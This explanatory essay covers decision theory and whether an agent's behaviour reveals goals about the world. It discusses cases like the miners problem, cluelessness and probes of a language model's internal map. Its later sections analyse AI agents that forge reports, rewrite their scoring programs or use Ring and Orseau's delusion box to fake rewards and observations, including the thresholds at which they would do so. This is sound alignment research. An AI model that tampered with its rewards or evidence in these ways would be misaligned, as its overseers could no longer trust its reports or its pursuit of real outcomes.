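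Economists often call von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory "objective" and Savage's "subjective" because of where the probabilities come from. Buchak, however, describes von Neumann and Morgenstern as replacing objective utility with subjective utility, because of where the values come from. A person offered one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries knows the odds, so subjective and objective expected utility are the same. Alice doesn't know the true chances in her table, so hers can differ. Thoma, in another chapter called *Decision Theory*, notes that some writers use "risk" for choices with known odds and "uncertainty" for choices like Alice's, where the agent has to judge the odds.

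Philosophers have added further senses of utility. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that a rational choice maximises the expectation of a kind of objective goodness, rather than expected utility as a measure of the agent's preferences. Wedgwood leaves open which probabilities to use. On this view, someone could calculate with accurate chances and still choose badly because they want the wrong things.

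In ethics, "subjective" and "objective" often describe kinds of rightness. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act objectively right if you ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if you ought to do it given what you have reason to believe. The agent's actual beliefs don't determine subjective rightness in this sense, because Parfit thinks unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. If Alice's 0.7 came from misreading a report about nets, choosing Nets would maximise her subjective expected utility, but Parfit might still call the choice subjectively wrong.

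### Choosing an option known not to be the best

Alice can hope that Nets is the best option, but in the miners problem the rescuer chooses an option that is certain not to be the best. The rescuer can block one of two flooding shafts or neither, and chooses neither. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) traces the case to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Suppose the rescuer thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft and has a utility function that counts only the miners who actually survive.

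| Action | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if they are in B | Expected survivors | Probability that this is the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The rescuer blocks neither shaft, although blocking the one the miners are in would save one more life. Decision theorists call this kind of shortfall regret, and the rescuer accepts a regret of one life to avoid an even chance of losing nine more. Blocking A would save more lives in expectation only if the rescuer's credence that the miners were in A exceeded 0.9.

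Caring about actual consequences is different from following the rule "do what is actually best". The rescuer can't follow that rule, because the available information doesn't determine which shaft to block. The rescuer could follow the rule "do what is most likely to be best", but that means blocking one shaft, with an even chance that all ten miners die. This rule suits an agent with a different utility function, which gives 1 for picking the best option and 0 for anything else. Such an agent cares about its record of correct choices. If a hundred rescuers independently faced this problem, they would save 900 of the 1,000 miners if they all blocked neither shaft, and about 500 if each picked a shaft to block.

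The sceptical argument relied on the fact that Alice pays for nets whether or not they would save the child. The rescuer likewise blocks neither shaft, whichever one the miners are in, and someone who cared only about how many miners lived would do the same. A choice that stays the same when facts unknown to the agent change is therefore no evidence that the agent is indifferent to those facts.

Maximizing the expected number of survivors is different from simply being cautious. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four miners. A rescuer who always guarded against the worst result would again block neither, because blocking the wrong shaft would save fewer. But the expected number of survivors would be 4, compared with 5 for blocking a shaft, so the rescuer who counts lives would now block one.

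This variation also shows that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the right choice. In both versions, saving all ten is best, the guaranteed result comes next, and losing everyone is worst. Kolodny and MacFarlane make the same point about a driver at a blind crossroads. Speeding through is very probably best, because there is very probably no other car, but a driver who slows down is right to do so. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the driver could reasonably speed through, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes would be the same. They use the example against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. Moore's suggestion also can't justify blocking neither shaft, since that has no chance of turning out best.

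There is still an argument that the rescuer should block a shaft. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuer ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so the rescuer ought to block one of the shafts. Each step looks sound, but the conclusion contradicts the obvious answer. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" means that we ought to block A given our information plus the supposition that the miners are there. This can be true without implying that we ought to block A whenever the miners are in A. Their reply requires giving up modus ponens, a standard rule of logic, for conditionals of this kind, which is a major concession. But the rescuer can reject the conclusion without settling the logic, because the expected totals already show that acting on it would be a mistake.

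The facts still matter to the rescuer once somebody knows them. Suppose a passer-by has heard voices from shaft A and tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block A." Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that the passer-by is disagreeing with the rescuer, not merely reporting what the rescuer's evidence supports. They object to splitting "ought" into an objective and a subjective sense because the two speakers would then be using the word differently and not disagreeing. If the passer-by is reliable, the rescuer should welcome the correction, since the plan to block neither shaft was only a way of saving miners.

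### What makes an action right

Philosophers disagree about which standard an act must meet to be right. Most of the dispute concerns utilitarians, who want the best consequences for everybody, but the arguments also apply to agents with narrower goals. The traditional utilitarian view is that an act is right if its actual outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Critics object that this is impractical, because people often can't tell which act will have the best outcome.

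Feldman describes two replies. The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that an act is right if it maximises expected rather than actual utility. Others, including Mark Timmons, keep actual utility as the criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and add expected utility as a decision procedure for people who lack the facts. On the second view, Alice's choice of Nets was right because the child lived, and she was also right to choose it by calculating expected utility from her credences, even though that method could have led her to a wrong act.

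Jackson's main example is a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient John. Drug B would certainly cure him but have unpleasant side effects. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill doesn't know which. Feldman gives a complete cure a value of 100, death −100, a cure with side effects 75, and no treatment −50. The expected utility of prescribing either A or C is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 75 for B. Jackson says we would be horrified if Jill prescribed anything but B, even if her gamble happened to cure John. He concludes that no one can be guided by the fact that an act would have the best results, because a guide to action has to be available to the agent's mind.

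Jackson's argument and the sceptical argument about Alice both start from the fact that only what is in a person's head can guide a choice. But Jackson's conclusion is about what Jill should use to choose, not what she can want. She should prescribe B because it gives her the best prospect of a healthy patient, and this wouldn't be a reason if she could care only about her own estimates.

Feldman replies that expected utility is even harder to work out than actual utility. Jill would have to list all her alternatives. One website lists at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and she could combine them and vary the doses. For each alternative, she would need to list every possible outcome and its value and probability. Relying on her own opinions wouldn't help, because she has none about the probability of most of these outcomes. John would die long before she could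 finish the calculation.

Some defenders of expected utility accept this and allow rough estimates. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested tossing a penny when we can't decide between a probable small benefit and an improbable great one. Feldman thinks this gives up expected utility's supposed advantage, because if guessing is good enough for expected utility, it should also be good enough for people trying to find the act with the highest actual utility.

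Feldman is right that nobody can carry out the full calculation, but the two kinds of guess can lead to different actions. If Jill guesses which drug would actually be best, she will choose A or C, because she knows B isn't the best. If she makes a rough guess at the expected utilities, she will choose B, and she can do this without considering 24,000 drugs. Thoma describes a related defence by James Joyce, that people may rationally simplify a decision when they have good reason to believe the full version would give the same answer. Thoma also points out that expected utility could be a good standard for judging choices even if most people did better by following simpler rules.

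Feldman also gives counterexamples to the idea that expected utility settles whom to blame. One doctor is too drunk to finish the calculations, hands over the first bottle in the drawer, and happens to pick the drug with the highest expected utility. Another works carefully, but a burst of solar radiation disturbs the calculator, so this doctor prescribes a drug with a lower expected utility. Only the drunk doctor deserves blame. Blame seems to depend on how people reached their choice, which none of the three standards measures.

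Parfit suggests that objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal, but that people should aim at subjective rightness when they decide what to do. He says that if Hitler's parents had known the consequences of having a child, it would have been wrong for them to have one. They couldn't have known, so nobody should blame them. On this account, the actual-outcome view and the expected-utility view differ little in practice. On both views, the rescuer should block neither shaft, and should change plans when someone reliable says where the miners are. The views differ mainly over which act to call "right" when a sensible choice turns out badly.

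### Consequences nobody could foresee

The example of Hitler's parents leads to another objection, called cluelessness, which James Lenman set out in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Many ordinary acts affect which people are born, and the effects continue for centuries through their descendants. We can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences, so if rightness depends on all the actual consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right. In one of Feldman's imagined outcomes, Jill prescribes aspirin, John feels well enough to be affectionate with his wife, and they have a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler, but who imprisons someone who would otherwise have become even worse.

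Alice avoids this problem as long as she cares only about whether one child lives. If she cared equally about everyone the child might affect, the difference of 0.2 between her totals for Nets and Clinic could be negligible compared with the later effects. A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Saving a child might lead to a tyrant in three hundred years, but so might failing to save one, and if Alice has no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities add the same amount to both totals. This reply helps Alice choose, but she still doesn't know which choice will actually have the best consequences.

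Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this kind of reply for simple cases but thinks it fails for more complex ones, where we have specific reasons to expect large good effects and others to expect large bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, which could help its economy or strain its resources. These considerations are too specific to cancel out by symmetry, and Alice may be unable to assign the effects even rough probabilities that she has reason to trust. In that case she has no definite expected utility to maximise.

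Cluelessness is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to choose acts by their total consequences, whether actual or expected. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people can care about those consequences, since people distressed by their cluelessness usually want their acts to do good and can't tell whether they will.

### When news is worth having

An agent that cares about outcomes often has reason to learn more before it chooses. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a later choice, and raises it if the information might change the choice.

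Suppose that Alice's credence of 0.5 for Clinic comes from not knowing whether the clinic has a doctor. She thinks it is equally likely to have one or not, and that the child's chance of surviving would be 0.9 with a doctor and 0.1 without one. Before paying for anything, she can find out by making a free telephone call. If she doesn't call, she chooses Nets, with an expected utility of 0.7. If she calls, she will choose Clinic if there is a doctor and Nets if there isn't, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. The call raises her expected utility by 0.1 because half the time it would lead her to a better option. If the two chances for Clinic were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, she would choose Nets whatever she heard, so the call wouldn't raise her expected utility.

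The proof compares choosing now with choosing after the news. Let a* be the action that looks best now, and let d be a possible piece of news. The agent can always ignore the news and take a* anyway. By the law of total expectation, the expected utility of doing so is

Σ P(d) × E[U | a*, d] = E[U | a*], summed over all possible news d

After hearing d, the agent can instead take whichever action then looks best. For every d, that action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a*, and it is higher when another action looks better than a*. The average of these expected utilities over all possible news is therefore at least E[U | a*]. This assumes that getting the news doesn't itself lower utility or change the options or outcomes, and that the agent expects to interpret the news correctly and still have the same goal afterwards.

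Even a reliable report can be worthless by this measure. Suppose a listener at the surface can tell the rescuer which shaft the miners are in, and is right 80% of the time. Blocking the shaft the listener names would save 8 miners on average, fewer than the 9 the rescuer can save for certain, so the report would not change the rescuer's best choice. The report has value only if the listener is right more than 90% of the time. At 95%, following it would save 9.5 miners on average, so its value would be 0.5 lives.

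Good's theorem is about expectations, so it doesn't guarantee a better result. If Alice had learned the true chances for free, she would have switched from Nets to Clinic. By the true chances, the switch is an improvement from 0.4 to 0.6, but the child who lives in the original example would have died.

News that arrives after Alice has made her only gift can't change anything she does, so it adds nothing to her expected utility. If it costs money that could have helped the child, buying it lowers her expected utility. If a report on the child's fate would use up enough of her money to reduce her credence that the child lives from 0.7 to 0.69, she should refuse it, even though she cares only about whether the child lives. An agent that maximised its own later estimate would also refuse, since an honest report leaves that estimate unchanged on average. But an agent that wanted to receive good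 news, and got no utility from silence, would pay for the 0.69 chance of receiving some.

Most people in Alice's position would probably want to know how the child fared. If they would pay just for the relief of knowing, they care about their own peace of mind as well as the child, and their utility function should include both. Alice would have another reason to pay if she planned to give again next year, because a report on this child might change where she sends the money.

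## What behaviour can and cannot show about a goal

An agent whose utility function doesn't include the child could make all the same choices as Alice, including paying for the nets and turning down Letter. Someone who watched those choices would probably conclude that Alice cares about the child, but no number of observed choices could rule out the other utility function. A comment under *The Pointers Problem* proves this.

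### Averaging out the child

Divide the variables in the agent's model into what it observes (o), what it does (a) and the latent variables (l), such as the child's survival. The agent's utility function u(o, a, l) may depend on all of them. Now define a second function that averages over the latent variables, using the agent's own credences as weights:

u′(o, a) = E[u | o, a] = Σ P(l | o, a) × u(o, a, l), summed over all l

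The only inputs to u′ are observations and actions. By the law of total expectation, which also made the outcome and estimate procedures agree, its expected value for an action a is

E[u′ | a] = Σ P(o | a) × E[u | o, a] = E[u | a], summed over all o

Every action gets the same score from both functions, so an agent that maximises u′ acts exactly like one that maximises u, as long as they break ties the same way.

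The proof also covers a series of choices. We replace o and a inside u′ with the full history, and compare policies (rules that pick an action after every possible history) instead of single actions. A policy affects the child only through the actions it produces, so once we know the history, we learn nothing more about the child from the policy. Every policy then has the same expected value under u and u′. An observer can't tell the two agents apart by sending them messages or making them surprising offers, because these are parts of histories.

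| Option | What Alice observes | u if the child lives | u if the child dies | u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Clinic | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Letter | A note reporting success | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent with u′ gets 0.7 from Nets whether the child lives or dies, but it still pays for the nets and refuses Letter, just as Alice does. Deceiving its later self would not help, because u′ is calculated from the credences Alice has now, which a false note can't change.

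The refusal depends on u′ taking the action into account as well as the observation. Suppose again that a visitor will report from the village after Alice pays for nets, and that a good report looks exactly like the note that comes with Letter. u′ assigns that paper a value of about 0.95 after Nets and 0.2 after Letter, but an observation-based utility function must assign it the same value in both cases. Since Letter is certain to produce the paper and Nets may produce a bad report instead, an observation-based function could favour Nets only if it rated a bad report above a good one.

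*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the kinds of things an agent can value, gives the example of a woman who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. We could say that she cares only about her observations, but intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation. If she also refuses drugs that would make her happy, we could say that she cares only about her internal states, but hates the state of having decided to take the drugs. Both descriptions fit her behaviour, but according to the essay they are more complicated than saying that she cares about the world.

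### Where the two goals come apart

The two agents are sure to make the same choices only while they keep the prior, the credences used to construct u′. If a surgeon or a programmer replaced Alice's credences with the true chances, 0.4 for Nets and 0.6 for Clinic, an agent with u would recalculate and switch to Clinic. An agent with u′ would still pay for nets, because it has 0.7 and 0.5 stored as the values of two histories. The credences have to be changed directly. If a doctor told Alice the true chances instead, the conversation would be part of a history that u′ already has a value for, so the agents would still agree.

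The same difference appears if Alice hands her decision to a friend who knows the true chances. The friend will support the clinic if they adopt u, but if they adopt u′ they will pay for nets, even knowing that this makes the child more likely to die. For a similar reason, the rewriting does not preserve regret, which is how much less an agent obtains than it would have if it had known the true environment.

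u′ is also far more complicated than u. Specifying Alice's u takes two numbers, one for each thing that can happen to the child, while specifying u′ takes a number for every history. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million histories after ten steps. A shorter description of u′ could give u and the prior and say to take the average, but that description of the goal would mention the child.

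*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* compares this to a fact about finite automata, simple abstract machines that read strings of symbols. Any nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next steps, has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings but is usually exponentially larger. We can call a machine nondeterministic if that is the simpler description of it. The essay suggests that we might likewise say an agent has goals about its environment if that is the simplest account of what it does.

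Looking for the simplest account of an agent's behaviour can't reveal a concern that never affects its choices. Suppose Alice also wants a stranger in Mumbai to be happy, but nothing she does can affect the stranger. Her utility is then f(child) + g(stranger), and the expected value of g is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action has the highest total. Alice would behave the same way if she loved the stranger, hated the stranger or didn't care, and the simplest account of her behaviour would leave the stranger out. Wentworth nevertheless insists that such concern is real, and points out that it takes the agent no effort, since the agent only has to work out how the totals differ to choose an action.

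An observer could learn more by offering Alice a way to help the stranger. But the stranger died centuries ago, so the observer would have to deceive Alice to make the offer.

### Utility functions and reward functions

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, usually describes goals with a reward function. The function gives the agent a number at each step, based on the agent's history so far. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, asks when a reward function is equivalent to a utility function over possible worlds. A world here includes the agent's whole history and everything the agent doesn't see.

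If the agent knows how many steps it will take, we can convert rewards into utilities and utilities into rewards. To convert rewards into utilities, we set each world's utility to the sum of the rewards along its history. To convert utilities into rewards, we choose any policy as a reference and set the reward at each step to the change in expected utility, calculated as though the agent will follow that policy from then on. These changes add up to the final expected utility minus the initial one, which no choice can affect. Maximising total reward therefore leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility.

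Converting between rewards and utility functions is less reliable when there is no last step. If rewards are bounded and count for less the later they arrive, they always have an equivalent bounded utility function. Armstrong proves the reverse, that a utility function has equivalent rewards, only for utility functions that give less and less weight to the distant future, and even then the rewards may be unbounded.

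In Armstrong's example of a failure, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. The utility is 1 if the agent chooses B forever and 0 if it ever chooses A. The reference policy is to always choose A. The expected utility under this policy is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer B. This shows that the reference policy matters, but a different reward function, such as one that penalises the first choice of A, would avoid the failure.

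A harder case is a utility function that assigns 1 if the agent chooses B infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The agent can put off B for a billion steps and still get the full utility. But if rewards are bounded and shrink with delay, anything that far away adds almost nothing to their total. If the total were the same for every history in which the agent chooses B infinitely often, it would have to be just as high when the agent never chooses B.

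Both conversions also require exact probabilities, so Armstrong claims the equivalence only for logically omniscient agents, which know everything that follows from their beliefs. Armstrong thinks designers of real agents will find utility functions more useful when they know which outcome they want, and reward functions more useful when they know which local moves are good.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

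The equivalence between u and u′ holds even for an observer who knows Alice's credences. Inferring her goal is harder for an observer who doesn't know them. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a player in the last round of a game who could have reason to bet either because they believe they have the better hand and want to win money, or because they believe they have the worse hand and want to lose money.

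The same two explanations fit Alice's choice. Imagine someone who wants the child to die, and whose credences that the child will live are 0.3 for Nets, 0.5 for Clinic and 0.8 for Letter. Their expected utilities are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the same as Alice's, so they also pay for nets.

Savage's method avoids this problem by looking at a person's choices among many bets. But as Wentworth observes, people can't bet on something if nobody can tell how it turned out. A visitor to the village could settle a bet on the child, but Alice would learn the result from the payment, so the case would no longer be about something she never learns.

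In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) also drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. A planner that always picks the best action for one goal behaves just like a planner that always picks the worst action for the opposite goal. They prove that behaviour can't determine a unique pair of planner and reward function, and that preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve the problem. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve it either, though it helps with some other ambiguities.

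Behaviour can rule out some goals. In an example from *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, the world consists of a single switch, and the agent always flips it. If the agent preferred one position, it would leave the switch there. So unless the agent is indifferent between the two positions, it can't be maximising a utility function that depends only on the switch's position.

### Whether there is anything more to find

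One response to these results is that there is no further fact about what the agent wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. When the agent is a person, this seems like a fact because humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. On this reading, "Alice wants the child to live" is a convenient description of Alice, and the description using u′ is equally accurate but harder to use.

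A commenter quoted in the essay suggests another reading, in which internal structure can settle which goal an agent has. The commenter grants that simplicity gives no reason to prefer a planner with a goal over a reversed planner with the reversed goal. But simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who is perfectly incompetent at pursuing a bad one, since their brains would presumably work differently.

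The same could be true of u and u′. One robot might store two numbers for the child's fate and a separate set of credences, and combine them whenever it makes a choice. Another might store a long table of histories with a value for each. They would behave identically, but an engineer could tell them apart by opening them up. The engineer could also make the first robot switch to Clinic by changing its credences, while the second has no separate credences to change. For these robots, the choice between u and u′ seems to be more than a matter of convenience.

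The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and goals even to a thermostat. *Locality of goals*, an essay about how far an agent's goals extend beyond the agent itself, explains that Dennett took a simple thermostat's goals to be about the state of its sensor, not the heat in the room. If the thermostat also had a camera, knew its location and could infer the temperature from all its inputs, its goals would be more about heat.

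A commenter on that essay objected that no goals are really about the environment, because a system can only check its inputs, internal state and outputs, and that people are just complex thermostats. The commenter is right about what a system can check, but that doesn't make the two thermostats equivalent. If someone holds a candle to the sensor in a cold room, the simple thermostat turns off the heating. The more sophisticated one may work out that the room is still cold and leave the heating on.

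Examining a system's internals won't always settle what its goal is. Each reading of a simple thermostat's sensor corresponds to one internal state, so according to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, it is equally simple to describe the thermostat as wanting a certain reading or a certain internal state. The thermostat doesn't have enough structure to favour either description.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

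An agent's internal structure can presumably show that it has goals about the world only if the agent has some model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model.

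The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent always observes the current state. It also receives instructions, such as to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For every instruction up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or any particular design.

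Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent either-or instructions and seeing which alternative it pursues. For example, suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. The agent must pull it 100 times and aim for either more than r openings or at most r, using its first move to show which it has chosen. A capable agent will choose "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If it switches when r is around 70, its behaviour implies that the lever works about 70% of the time.

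If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, this is about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.1 for one that is only half as likely to succeed. So an agent that can handle long sequences must have learned a lot, even if it is fairly unreliable. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

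The result does not extend to agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains accurate information about what its actions do, but it doesn't show whether the agent's goal is u or u′. The procedure's only input is the agent's policy, which is the same for both goals, so it would return the same model for both. Using the procedure also requires knowing which goal the agent is pursuing, which is what is in dispute about Alice. And the theorem doesn't cover unobserved variables such as the child's survival. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it couldn't observe the whole environment. They don't claim that the agent uses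 the recovered model to plan.

Richens and colleagues do describe a version that recovers what the agent believes. It assumes that the agent performs well according to its own model, whether or not the model is right. In an environment that met the other assumptions, someone with Alice's mistaken credences would reveal a probability near 0.7 instead of the true 0.4. But they point out that Savage's theorem may fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

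### Looking for a goal inside a language model

Since behaviour leaves much about an agent's goals uncertain, some researchers look at internal representations directly. *The limits of predicting agents from behaviour* argues for designing and inferring the world models of AI systems, because there are provable limits to what we can learn about their decisions from observation alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model.

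The model had to move through a square grid to a goal square, one step at a time. At every step it received a text map showing its position, the walls and the goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from completely open to maze-like. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout rather than to some accidental feature of the map.

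In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only those moves might think the model wanted the key.

To see what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from these numbers what was in each square. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe that was a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1%. The positions the probes predicted for the model and the goal were within two steps of the true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

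The decoded maps can help show whether a bad move was reasonable given what the model apparently believed. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Alice's wish to save the child is likewise distinct from her overrating of nets. But with only four possible moves, and often more than one optimal move, some wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, with about 87% optimal. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred representation into a single best guess.

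Probes could also predict the model's next action, with 41.5% accuracy before it wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Over the same period, their accuracy in decoding information about the map fell from 75% to 60%. The model may have used the layout less once it had selected a move.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a version of the grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the map itself or just before the answer. Altering a single layer had no effect at the kind of position where the probes had read the map. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

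This kind of intervention resembles replacing Alice's credences from outside, which is how one could tell u from u′. But the text map showed the goal square at every step, so the study couldn't test for a goal about something the model never observes. A closer test would hide the goal square and never reveal whether the model had reached it. Researchers would then need to find the model's representation of the square's probable location, change only that, and see whether the model headed somewhere new.

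## Agents that can falsify their own evidence

An agent that wants good reports about a child behaves just like one that wants the child to live, as long as saving the child is the only way to get a good report. The two behave differently once there is another way to get one, such as falsifying the report.

Suppose Alice hands her budget to a machine that shares her credences. Whatever the machine does, a field worker will visit the village and send the machine an accurate report. A scoring program inside the machine turns the report into a number, 1 for a report that the child lives and 0 for a report that the child has died. The machine can pay for nets, or it can tamper in one of two ways. Forge replaces the field worker's report with a report that the child lives. Rewrite leaves the report alone and changes the scoring program so that every report gets a 1. Either kind of tampering uses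 up the budget, leaving the machine with a credence of only 0.2 that the child lives.

| What the machine maximises | Nets | Forge | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal (the scoring program's later output) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Observation-based utility | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Present utility function, applied to predicted futures | 0.7 | 1 or 0.2, depending on what the function takes in | 0.2 |
| State-based utility | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

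A machine that maximises its reward signal predicts what number the scoring program will produce. Both kinds of tampering guarantee a score of 1, so it prefers either one to the nets.

With an observation-based utility function, the machine predicts the report and applies the function to it. Forge still guarantees a good report, but under Rewrite the report will be accurate and will probably record the child's death. The machine's current function gives that report a 0, whatever score the altered program would give it later.

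Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that agents should score predicted futures with their current utility function. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls such a machine an "observation-utility" agent. The term refers to which function does the scoring and, despite the name, that function could take either reports or the child's actual fate as input. Demski's example is a system that has learned to recognise bridge-building from camera images. It has no reason to change what it counts as bridge-building, but it can meet that standard by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. In Alice's case, the same system would refuse Rewrite and choose Forge.

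A machine with a state-based utility function about the child scores both kinds of tampering at 0.2 and pays for the nets. This assumes that it, too, scores Rewrite with its present function. If it used the function it would have after the rewrite, Rewrite would score 1, even though the original function was about the child. To resist both kinds of tampering, a machine therefore needs a utility function about the child and has to score the future with its present function.

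### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned the problem of forged inputs into a formal one in 2011. Their agents are variants of AIXI, the idealised learner. Between the agent and the world they place a delusion box, which applies a function d to everything the world sends:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation the world produces and o is the one the agent receives. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box to run, so the agent can choose any d. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

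| Agent | What it maximises | Whether it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Yes, if faking success is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
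| Knowledge-seeking | How much it will have learned by some later time | Not consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two expected rewards. Let p be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box yields at least p, because the box supplies a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving the box alone yields at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1. This upper bound assumes that honest work would earn full reward if there were no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.7, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 77% sure it exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

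The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty that the box will work, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the box would let it fake success in three steps with probability p, while really succeeding would take ten steps. Faking success is then worth p/8 and real success is worth 1/1024, so the agent fakes it if p exceeds 1/128.

A reinforcement-learning agent can alter only the reward in each observation, so it can keep learning about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations, so they can no longer learn about the world. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because the box gives full reward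 for as long as the program survives.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the world from signals it has made up. Its utility also depends only on its history, so goals that depend only on history don't always lead to self-deception. But this agent would be no use to Alice. It might put great effort into finding out whether the child had lived, but it would learn just as much if the child had died.

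Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". This follows from the utility functions they chose, which score only rewards, observations or predictions of observations, so it does not establish the sceptic's similar conclusion about all decision procedures. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though presented formally, are not complete proofs.

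### Scoring the model instead of the inputs

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history h, balancing how well each program q fits against its prior probability ρ(q):

q₀ = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q)

It then calculates utility from what that program implies about the world, where z is a possible sequence of the program's internal states:

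u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z), summed over all z

The second step is the same kind of averaging that turned Alice's u into u′. The result is a function of the history, which includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. So if the agent has switched on a delusion box, the calculation doesn't count the later observations as evidence about the world.

Hibbard works through an example with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At every step they change by these rules:

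- s becomes true if exactly one of the old r and the old v was true, and otherwise becomes false, except that 1% of the time it comes out the other way round.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

We can picture the agent's observations as two lamps, one showing s and the other showing v. The agent also has a switch, its delusion box, that disconnects the lamps from the hidden variables and lets the agent turn them on and off as it likes. At each step it guesses the value of "the variable that neither lamp shows", and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent learns the rules during a training period, then finds that the quoted description fits the variable r in its model.

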